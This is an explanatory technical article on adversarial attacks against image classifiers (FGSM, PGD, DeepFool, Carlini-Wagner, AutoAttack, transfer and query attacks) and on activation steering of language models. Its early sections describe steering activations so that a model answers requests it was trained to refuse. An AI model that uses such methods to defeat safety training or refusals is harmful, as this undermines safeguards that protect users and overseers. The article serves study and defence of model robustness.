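# Adversarial vulnerability of image classifiers and of language models under activation steering

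## What are adversarial examples, and what is activation steering?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph that a model has labelled correctly. The model then gives it a wrong label, such as "ostrich", although the photograph looks the same to a person. Activation steering is a way to change the behaviour of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Whoever runs the model adds a vector to its activations, the numbers it computes between question and answer. The steered model might write about weddings whatever the topic, or answer a request it was trained to refuse.

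Adversarial examples and activation steering involve nearly the same arithmetic. In both, someone adds one list of numbers to another, and a neural network (a long chain of simple calculations whose constants, the weights, come from training) carries the change through to the output. With an image, they add the numbers to the input pixels, whereas with a language model, they add them to the results of calculations partway through the network.

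### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, x. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers (Fort, 2023, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*). The network passes x through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by weights, sums the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer outputs one score per class, which makes 1,000 scores for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The softmax function turns these class scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

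Training needs a measure of error, the loss L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, then moves all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient measures how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little.

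An attacker can run the same calculus with the roles exchanged. Hold the weights still and differentiate with respect to the input instead. The result, written ∇ₓL, has one entry for each of the 150,528 pixel values, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up. For a small change δ to the image,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL

so the attacker knows for every value in the picture whether to raise or lower it, and which values matter most. Somebody who sprinkles random speckle over the image knows neither, and most of the speckle's effects cancel out.

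Knowing a model's weights helps an attacker more when the image has more pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a linear model, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, and the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by εmn. This change grows in proportion to n, which is very large for a photograph, even though no single input moves by more than ε.

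### The attacker's problem

The standard statement of the attacker's problem fits on one line:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation and ε the perturbation budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) centres its account of attack and defence on this formulation. The condition on the right is essential because without it the attacker could replace the photograph with one of an ostrich, and the classifier would make no mistake in calling it an ostrich. The budget is a rough proxy for what a person would see as a change. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel, for example, changes the list of numbers a great deal, but nobody will notice. Mądry and colleagues call for fuller measures of perceived similarity.

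The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers. The two most common are the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Take the photograph from above, with values from 0 to 255. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 1, an attacker can move every value up or down by one step, which no viewer could see. Moving every value by one step gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of √150,528, or about 388. Under an ℓ2 budget of 388, the attacker could still spread the change over the whole picture, but could also put all of it into a patch of 20 by 20 pixels and move each value there by 11 steps, or turn two values from black to full brightness. A claim that a classifier "resists attack" therefore means little without the norm and the ε. One step can be enough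 to fool an undefended network. Using an ε equal to the smallest step of an 8-bit image, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, gave to an ImageNet picture.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They chose a wrong label for an image, then searched for the smallest change, measured by ℓ2 length, that would make the classifier give that label. With this method they produced a set of ordinary-looking pictures that AlexNet, a well-known classifier, all labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such images was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

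Their comparison with random noise shows that the direction of a change can matter far more than its size. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pictures from MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. The noise made the digits hardly readable, but about half the pictures still got the right label. Perturbations computed against a particular network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, brought that network's accuracy to zero.

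An attacker needs the model's weights to compute ∇ₓL, and an attack that uses the weights and gradients is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. This makes the attack harder, but keeping the weights secret doesn't guarantee safety, because Szegedy and colleagues found that some of their adversarial images also fooled networks they had trained separately, including some trained on entirely different images.

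### How a language model produces an answer or a refusal

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words and pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models that Fort studied have vocabularies of around 50,000 tokens. An attacker can't change a token slightly, as they could a pixel's brightness, and can only replace it with another token.

Inside the model the numbers are continuous again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer begins by looking up a vector for each token, the embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what follows as a running sum. Each layer takes the current vector for a token, computes something from it, and adds the result back. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a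 layer does this in two steps:

x̃ = x + Attn(x for this token and all earlier ones)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The first step, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second step, a small network called an MLP, works on each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream, and "activations" is the general term for numbers that a network computes in this way. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. We can therefore treat a language model as a classifier with a huge number of classes, as Fort does.

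The vectors in the stream have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that no single entry has a special status, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, would not change the model's behavior. But a direction, which is a particular mixture of all the entries, can carry meaning. They also note that anything added to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A vector that someone adds from outside at one layer is therefore available to every layer after it.

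After its initial training, a language model will continue any kind of text, including harmful text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) names supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation as the two usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from sample requests paired with the replies the developers want. In preference optimisation, it learns from comparisons between replies, and training raises the probability of the better one. "Safety training" refers to both methods when they are used to teach refusal.

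The resulting refusals tend to contain stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". When asked for a defamatory article about an American president's drug habit, Llama-3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, replied in two sentences that it could not write one and offered other help. Arditi and colleagues could therefore detect refusals by searching for stock phrases. But a reply without such a phrase may be gibberish or harmless, so they also had a second model judge whether the text was unsafe.

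Companies may place separate filters around a model, but the model's own refusals come from the same next-token computation as its other replies. If something in the activations differs between a request the model refuses and one it answers, changing the activations might change whether the model refuses.

### Adding a vector to the activations

The basic operation of steering is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the residual-stream vector at some layer and token, v the steering vector, and α a number that sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. The weights stay as they were, and with α at zero the model is back to normal. The formula has barely changed since 2023: Xiong and colleagues use it in this form, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has it with the letter r for a vector that induces refusal.

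Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced the current form of activation steering in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it continued other text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love. Adding a vector for weddings at the most effective layer of OpenAI's GPT-2-XL raised the share of continuations containing wedding words from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

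Steering allows finer control than the obvious alternative, changing the prompt, because α can take any value while a word is either in the prompt or not. It also leaves the user's text unchanged, though Turner and colleagues grant that prompting takes fewer resources and is more flexible. In their test on toxic language, steering lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, an older open model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112, whereas the comparison prompt raised it to 0.200. OPT had not been trained to follow instructions, so the prompt was unlikely to work. On the newer Llama-3, steering lowered the score only slightly, from 0.114 to 0.108.

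Fine-tuning also differs from steering because it permanently changes the model's weights and requires computing gradients over many examples. This kind of steering needs only a few ordinary runs of the model, but it can probably do less. Turner and colleagues doubt that it could teach a model a new skill.

A few months later, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) broadened the programme and gave it its name. The paper separates reading from control. Reading means finding a direction that tracks some property, such as whether a statement is true. Control means adding that direction to the activations, subtracting it, or removing their component along it. The distinction matters because a direction that predicts honesty may only be correlated with it. To test whether the direction helps produce the behaviour, researchers change the activations along it and observe the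 output.

Both groups had earlier work to draw on. For years, researchers had made generated faces smile by shifting an image generator's internal vectors along a particular direction. In the paper that named adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues had also found that the images that most strongly activated a random direction in a layer had as much in common as those that most strongly activated a single unit. They concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations rather than in individual units, which is close to the premise of steering.

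### The two interventions side by side

| | Adversarial image | Steered language model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The pixel values, x + δ | The activations, h + αv; the prompt and the weights stay the same |
| What limits the change | A budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that stands in for human eyesight | The point at which the text falls apart |
| Who has access | Anyone who can submit an image; the gradient requires the weights | Whoever runs the model, or has downloaded its weights |
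| What the change fits | Usually one image | Usually many prompts, with the same v |
| What counts as success | A wrong label, or one wrong label in particular | A shift in behaviour, such as an answer in place of a refusal |

Image perturbations and steering vectors differ most in what limits their size. An image perturbation is meant to be too small to notice, because a person might look at the picture. No person looks at a residual stream, so a steering vector can be large. Turner and colleagues often multiplied the natural difference between their two prompts several times over. Output quality limits α. When the researchers steered film reviews towards the opposite sentiment, their measure of disfluency was 1.5 to 3 times worse than without steering. Comparing an ε for images with an α for activations therefore doesn't show which kind of model is more fragile.

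Success is also harder to define for language models. For image classifiers, researchers can measure robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. A reply to a harmful request has no single correct wording, so for language models they report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce, for example, a harmful answer. This rate depends on the judge that decides which answers are harmful.

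The two methods differ even more in the access they require. Sending an adversarial image to a classifier takes no special access, although designing the image may. Steering requires access to a model's internal activations, which Turner and colleagues observed that commercial APIs generally don't offer. A commercial model's own developers are therefore best placed to steer it, and they may have harmless reasons to do so. Xiong and colleagues list several, including reducing needless refusals, keeping a consistent persona and producing output in a strict data format. Unlike an adversarial example, which is an attack by definition, a steering vector is an attack only when someone uses it as one.

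## How does an attacker find a small change that fools an image classifier?

An attacker who has a classifier's weights can calculate a perturbation that fools it. For a linear classifier, the calculation is exact and takes one line. Neural networks aren't linear, and the attacks published since 2014 differ mainly in how they handle the nonlinearity.

### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, is the usual testing ground for attacks and defences. Each picture measures 32 by 32 pixels and so has 3,072 colour values, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a simple classifier tells cats from dogs by the sign of a single score,

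f(x) = w · x + b

where w holds one weight for each value and b is a constant. A perturbation δ moves this score by w · δ, whatever the picture shows. Let every weight have size 0.01, with a plus or a minus sign, and let the ℓ∞ budget be ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by ε and raises each value that has a negative weight by ε. All 3,072 small moves then pull the same way, and they add up to

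ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|) = ε‖w‖₁ = (8/255) × 30.72 ≈ 0.96

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the weights' sizes.

Now let a coin toss choose the direction for each value. Every value still moves by the full ε, but about half of the moves raise the score and half lower it. The average result is zero, and the typical distance from zero (the standard deviation) is

ε‖w‖₂ = (8/255) × 0.01 × √3072 ≈ 0.017

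The calculated change shifts the score by √3072, or about 55, times as much as a typical random one. If a picture has a score of 0.5, the attacker can easily flip its label, while random signs will almost never do so. A random pattern has less than a one in ten million chance of achieving even a tenth of the worst-case shift, which is five and a half standard deviations from the average. A tester can't make up the difference with stronger noise, because 55 times 8/255 is about 1.7, and the whole range from black to full brightness is only 1.

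With 3,072 inputs, the factor can be at most 55, which requires weights of equal size. Weights drawn from a bell curve would give a factor of about 44. If only one weight were nonzero, a randomly chosen direction would match the attacker's half the time. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, the upper limit is about 388.

For the same reason, training a classifier on random noise does little to protect it from attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel. It mislabelled 86.2 per cent of the adversarial digits they computed against it, compared with 89.4 per cent for a similar network trained without the noise.

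### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no single w. It does have a gradient, ∇ₓL, and Goodfellow and colleagues put this in the place of the weights:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces each entry of the gradient with its sign, +1 or −1. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no other δ within the ℓ∞ budget would raise it further. Every pixel value moves by the full ε, even where the gradient is tiny, because the budget limits only the largest change, so moving one value doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

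The method is therefore exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and it had an error rate of 1.6 per cent on ordinary digits. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99 per cent. A quarter of the brightness range is a large change, but people can still read the digits easily because they are almost pure black and white.

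The method needs only one gradient, which takes about as much computation as one training step on the same picture. The earlier method of Szegedy and colleagues ran a long optimisation for each image. The faster method made it practical to produce thousands of adversarial examples, including during training as a defence.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used FGSM to make the field's most famous adversarial example, a one-step change that fooled GoogLeNet in 2014. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the network labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent. A safeguard that rejected low-confidence answers would have accepted the "gibbon" label and might have rejected the "panda" one. High confidence in wrong answers was also common in the digit experiments, where one network averaged 97.6 per cent confidence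 on the adversarial digits it got wrong.

### What changes when the network is not linear

The gradient describes how the loss changes at one point. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network is linear within each region of its input space, and its slope changes at the boundaries between regions, where a unit switches on or off. An attacker who changes thousands of pixel values at once may cross many of these boundaries, and the direction that raised the loss at the start may lower it farther along.

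*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compared single-step and many-step attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. FGSM, which takes a single step, produced some wrong label for every image when ε could be as large as necessary. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and lowers the loss for that label instead of raising it for the true one. When the target was chosen at random, FGSM succeeded for only 2 per cent of images, while taking many small steps, with a fresh gradient for each, succeeded for 99 per cent.

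Carlini and Wagner also moved in a straight line from an original image to its adversarial version and recorded the target class's score along the way. On two small-image collections, the score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, so the networks were not wildly curved. But the gradient at the original image is an unreliable guide to this straight path to the wrong label.

In the linear example, a perturbation within the budget can change the score by at most 0.96, so an image with a score of 1.2 is safe from all of these perturbations. Large networks have no equivalent formula for the maximum change because they are nonlinear. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed attack may have missed a perturbation that works. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack may lower the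 measured figure.

### Projected gradient descent

The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and look again after each one. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)))

where η is the step size and P, the projection, moves the result to the nearest point that the budget allows. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping every value to within ε of its original, and to the valid range of brightness. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient divided by its length, a variant that *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) writes out beside the first, and shrinks the total change back to length ε whenever it grows too long.

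If a pixel has a value of 100 and the budget is 8, FGSM changes it to 92 or 108 in one step. PGD with a step size of 2 might move it to 102 and then 104, where the slope may reverse because the other pixels have changed too. The value then falls and can end at 92. If the slope never reverses, the value reaches 108 after four steps and clipping keeps it there. On a linear classifier the slope never reverses, so PGD with enough steps ends at the same perturbation as FGSM.

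The loss can have several peaks within the budget, so attackers often start from a random allowed point and run the search more than once. Mądry and colleagues explored these peaks experimentally and found their structure "surprisingly tractable". They proposed PGD as the "ultimate" attack among those that use only gradients. They based this claim on experiments rather than a proof, and it depends on the gradients being usable.

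### DeepFool and the distance to a boundary

With FGSM and PGD, the attacker fixes the budget and maximises the loss. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The size of that change gives each image's distance to the decision boundary.

For a linear classifier, the boundary is the set of points where w · x + b = 0. Let x₀ be an image with score f(x₀). A change r reaches the boundary when

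w · r = −f(x₀)

Any r splits into a part along w and a part q at right angles to it, so r = aw + q with w · q = 0. It follows that

w · r = a‖w‖₂² and ‖r‖₂² = a²‖w‖₂² + ‖q‖₂²

The sideways part q makes the change longer and does nothing to the score, so the shortest path has q = 0. That leaves a = −f(x₀)/‖w‖₂², and therefore

r = −f(x₀) w / ‖w‖₂², with length |f(x₀)| / ‖w‖₂

The shortest path to the boundary is parallel to the weight vector, and its length is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of that vector. In the example with 3,072 inputs, ‖w‖₂ is about 0.55, so a picture with a score of 0.5 lies about 0.90 from the boundary. If the change is spread evenly, each value changes by 0.016, or roughly four brightness steps. In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is |f(x₀)| / ‖w‖₁, and the signs of the weights determine the direction in which each value changes, as in FGSM.

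With more than two classes, the current class has a boundary with each of the others. The distance to the boundary with class k is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The nearest boundary may not be with the class that has the second-highest score, because the distance also depends on how quickly the gap closes as the image changes.

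DeepFool applies this formula to a network by treating the network as linear at each step. The attacker computes the gradients of the class scores at the current point, moves to the nearest of the flat boundaries that this approximation gives, and repeats until the label changes. The researchers then lengthened the total change by 2 per cent so that the image would land past the boundary rather than on it.

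For GoogLeNet, DeepFool found changes with an average length of 0.19 per cent of the image's own length. FGSM needed 4.7 per cent, about 25 times as much. This comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because it measures Euclidean length, whereas FGSM spreads its change evenly over all pixels. FGSM also used one ε for the whole collection, large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of the images, so easy images received far larger changes than they needed. The original optimisation of Szegedy and colleagues is a fairer comparison. On one CIFAR-10 network, it found changes of nearly the same size as DeepFool's, but took more than 50 seconds per image, while DeepFool took about one second.

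DeepFool moves toward the nearest decision boundary at each step without revisiting earlier steps, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't claim that it finds the smallest possible change. Carlini and Wagner soon found smaller ones. Against Inception v3, their attack needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.32 to produce any wrong label, while DeepFool needed 0.91.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner designed their attack partly to test a defence called defensive distillation, which had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent. In this defence, a second network learns from the output probabilities of a first network with the same architecture. During training, the softmax divides the class scores by a constant such as 100. This division is removed after training, leaving class scores about 100 times larger than normal.

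Suppose the three highest scores are 12, 10 and 4. Softmax gives the first class a probability of about 88 per cent, and the loss changes when the scores change. With scores of 1,200, 1,000 and 400, the classifier makes the same decision, but the first probability is so close to one that a computer rounds it to exactly one. The gradient of the usual loss then rounds to zero. FGSM and any other method that follows this gradient have no direction in which to change the image, even though adversarial examples still exist.

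Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by working with the class scores before softmax, written Z. For a target class t, their ℓ2 attack looks for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

g(x′) = max(the highest Zᵢ(x′) among the other classes − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive as long as some other class scores higher than the target. With κ = 0, it falls to zero once the target's score matches the highest of the others. With a larger κ, the attack must make the classifier more confident in its mistake. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the image never reaches the target class, and if it is too large, the change is larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore repeated the search with different values of c and looked for the smallest that worked.

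Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. An attacker can ensure this by writing each new value as ½(tanh(uᵢ) + 1) and searching over u. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every choice of u gives a valid image. Clipping the values after each step would also keep them in range, but it can interfere with more complex optimisers.

The choice of loss made a large difference. In a comparison on handwritten digits with random targets, three losses built on the softmax probabilities found an adversarial example for only about half the images. The usual training loss always found one, but its changes averaged 4.35 in length, compared with 3.47 for the difference in class scores. Carlini and Wagner attributed the worse results to the shape of softmax. As the target's score rises steadily, its probability barely changes at first and then rises sharply. For one loss, the average gradient was about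 half a million times larger at the adversarial example than at the original image, so no single value of c works well at both points.

The attack succeeded on every image against defensive distillation. The defence only increased the average size of the change needed, from 0.33 to 0.60 for random targets on CIFAR-10. One of the older attacks would also have worked if the attacker had first divided the class scores by 100. Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking, which *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes as hiding gradients without fixing the underlying vulnerability.

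The same paper introduced versions for two other norms. ℓ∞ is awkward to minimise directly because it measures only the largest entry of δ. When the search reduces that entry, another becomes the largest, and the search can alternate between them without progressing. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every entry above a threshold and gradually lowered the threshold. To minimise ℓ0, the number of changed pixels, they ran the ℓ2 attack repeatedly and each time froze the pixel that had contributed least. On Inception v3, whose input has 89,401 pixels, changing an average of 48 was enough to produce some wrong label.

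Their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though none took more than a few minutes per image.

### AutoAttack

By 2020, researchers had proposed many defences and broken a good number of them. The broken defences had often passed their original tests because those tests used PGD with badly chosen settings. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the defence's inventors have nothing to tune, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

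The first attack, APGD-CE, is PGD on the usual cross-entropy (CE) loss with an automatic step size. In ordinary PGD, the attacker fixes the step size η in advance, and the loss tends to level off after a few steps, so the number of iterations is a poor measure of an attack's strength. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far.

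The second, APGD-T, uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (logits are the class scores before softmax). If z₁ is the score of the correct class and z₂ and z₃ are the next two, the basic form of this loss is

−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

With scores of 12, 10 and 4, the ratio is −2/8, or −0.25. It stays at −0.25 when all three scores are 100 times larger, so inflated scores no longer deprive the attack of a usable gradient. The Carlini-Wagner difference also avoids softmax, but it grows with the scores, which can still cause problems in extreme cases. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the ratio against the nine most likely wrong classes.

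FAB, the third attack, minimises the size of the change, as DeepFool does, using a linear approximation of the boundary between the correct class and a target class. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random squares of the image and measures the effect on the output scores. It doesn't use gradients, so a defence can't stop it by hiding them.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 defended classifiers that had no random components. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the defence's own paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and 30 points for 8 of them. In the exception, the difference was 0.03 points, and the original test had used PGD with 180 restarts.

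The new loss mattered more than the automatic step size. Averaged over 43 of the classifiers, the best fixed-step PGD left a robust accuracy of 54.84 per cent with the usual loss. The automatic step size lowered this to 54.00, and switching to the ratio loss lowered it to 48.53. Much of the gap must come from classifiers on which the usual loss fails outright. On one CIFAR-10 model, APGD-CE left 89.48 per cent of images correctly classified, while the ratio loss left none.

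Results on another model show why the suite also needs a gradient-free attack. FAB did not fool the model on any image, so accuracy stayed at 79.28 per cent. APGD-T lowered it to 32.34 per cent, and the gradient-free Square Attack lowered it to 20.44 per cent. Robust accuracy, which counts only the images that the model classified correctly under every attack, was 18.50 per cent, compared with the 52.4 per cent claimed in the defence's paper.

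The four attacks improve much less on plain PGD when the classifier's gradients are informative. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 44.75 per cent under APGD-CE alone and 44.04 per cent under the full suite.

### Which attacks evaluators use in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is now the standard test. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, uses it to score every entry. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models on the leaderboard, across four tracks. Two tracks use CIFAR-10, one with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the other with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The other two use ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet. Researchers also run AutoAttack outside the leaderboard, for instance in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial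 Robustness* (2026), a study of how network design affects robustness.

PGD remains the usual choice when speed matters. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes a typical setup in which plain PGD checks the model after each pass through the training data, and APGD-CE and AutoAttack provide the final figures. Some papers still report accuracy under fixed-step PGD as "robust accuracy", although *Geometry Is Not Robustness* warns that such results are particularly sensitive to the attack's settings.

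Researchers still use the Carlini-Wagner attack to double-check ℓ2 distances. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses it alongside AutoAttack. They use FGSM mostly as a quick check. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) makes FGSM the main gradient-based test in a security audit, but acknowledges that it covers only one kind of attack. Passing FGSM is weak evidence of robustness because a single step often misses adversarial examples that several steps would find. Newer methods have largely replaced DeepFool, but FAB still uses its repeated linear approximation.

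Papers that report AutoAttack results may not have run the same attacks. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* lists only the two APGD attacks under that name and treats Square Attack as a separate test. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) calls robust accuracy measured with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack "protocol-specific". To compare two papers, a reader needs the list of attacks as well as the norm and the ε.

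Stronger attacks than AutoAttack may also exist. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review by a single independent researcher, cites an attack called Margin Decomposition that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It exploits cases where the gradient of one part of the loss outweighs that of another and sends the search in a poor direction. Talluri takes the figure from the original paper, so it is one group's result with its own method. Croce and Hein explicitly offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) follows an evaluation checklist that also calls for adaptive attacks, which a suite with fixed settings can't supply because each one is designed against a particular defence after studying how it works.

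## Do attacks on image classifiers work without the weights, and on real objects?

Gradient attacks need the network's weights and exact control over every pixel. Attackers usually don't have the weights of a commercial image service, and if they put a sticker on a road sign, they can't control the light, the viewing angle or the camera. Researchers have found ways around both obstacles, but how well they work depends heavily on the setting. Some attacks that succeeded on almost every laboratory image failed on most of the production cars that researchers later tried.

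### Training a copy of the target

Adversarial images often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools another. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used transfer to attack classifiers that returned only labels. To create one target, they uploaded MNIST digits to MetaMind, a company whose service trained networks on customers' data. The resulting classifier was 94.97 per cent accurate, and the researchers never saw its weights or design.

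They then trained a substitute, a network of their own that imitates the target. In one version, they started from 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. They asked the target to label the digits, trained the substitute on the answers, and made a new image from each old one:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x))

Here F_y is the substitute's output for the label y that the target gave to x, and λ is a small step size. The formula resembles FGSM, but it serves to choose informative images for the target to label. It shifts x in the direction in which the substitute's output changes fastest, and labels for the shifted images help locate the target's decision boundaries. The researchers had the target label the new images, then retrained the substitute. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 6,400 images after six rounds. They had also tried images of random noise, but the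 substitutes learned nothing useful from them.

The finished substitute classified only 67 per cent of digits correctly, yet MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 78.72 per cent of the images that the researchers made by running FGSM on it with ε = 0.3. A substitute that started from 150 MNIST test images raised this to 84.24 per cent. The same strategy reached 96.19 per cent against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94 per cent against one hosted by Google. Although the tests were properly blind, the researchers had created all these models in their own accounts, so they didn't attack a product that anyone relied on. The pixel changes allowed against MetaMind were also large, at up to 30 per cent of the brightness range. Against another digit classifier, which the team trained locally, 22.35 per cent of images transferred at ε = 0.25 and 85.22 per cent at ε = 0.5.

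A poor copy can be good enough because the attacker needs only the signs of its gradient, and not all of them have to be right. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, the best perturbation shifted the score by 0.96. Suppose a second classifier has weights of the same size, and a share p of them match the first classifier's in sign. The same perturbation then shifts the second classifier's score by

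(2p − 1) × 0.96

Even when p is only 60 per cent, the shift is 0.19, which is 11 times the typical effect of random signs. Papernot and colleagues found that their substitutes' gradients correlated with the target's.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) gives transfer rates from a few per cent to almost 100 per cent, depending on the two models and the data. The two models can be of different types. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic regression could both serve as substitutes for every type of classifier tested except decision trees.

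Targeted attacks transfer much less readily because the second network has to make the same mistake as the first. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that few targeted ImageNet examples transferred with existing methods. Many more did when the attacker optimised one image against several networks at once, presumably because such an image depends less on any single network's quirks. Some of these images also fooled Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels the researchers didn't know.

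### Querying the target directly

An attacker can also search by trial and error, without a copy of the target. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), the gradient-free member of AutoAttack, needs only the target's class scores. It starts by adding vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, that shift every colour value up or down by ε. It then picks a square at random, sets the change in each of its colour channels to +ε or −ε, and queries the target again. If the correct class's score has fallen relative to the highest score among the other classes, it keeps the square. Otherwise it discards it. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

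They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with ε = 0.05 (about 13 brightness steps) and allowed up to 10,000 queries per picture. Successful attacks took an average of 197 queries against Inception v3, 73 against ResNet-50 and 31 against VGG-16. The median on VGG-16 was a single query, so the opening stripes alone fooled it at least half the time. The attack failed on 0.3 per cent of pictures for Inception v3 and on almost none for the other two. The search was harder with an ℓ2 budget of 5. Against Inception v3, it took 1,100 queries on average and failed on 7.1 per cent of pictures.

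Squares work well because these networks apply filters to small blocks of neighbouring pixels, and a uniform square can shift every input of a filter at once. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs instead raised the average number of queries for ResNet-50 from 73 to 401.

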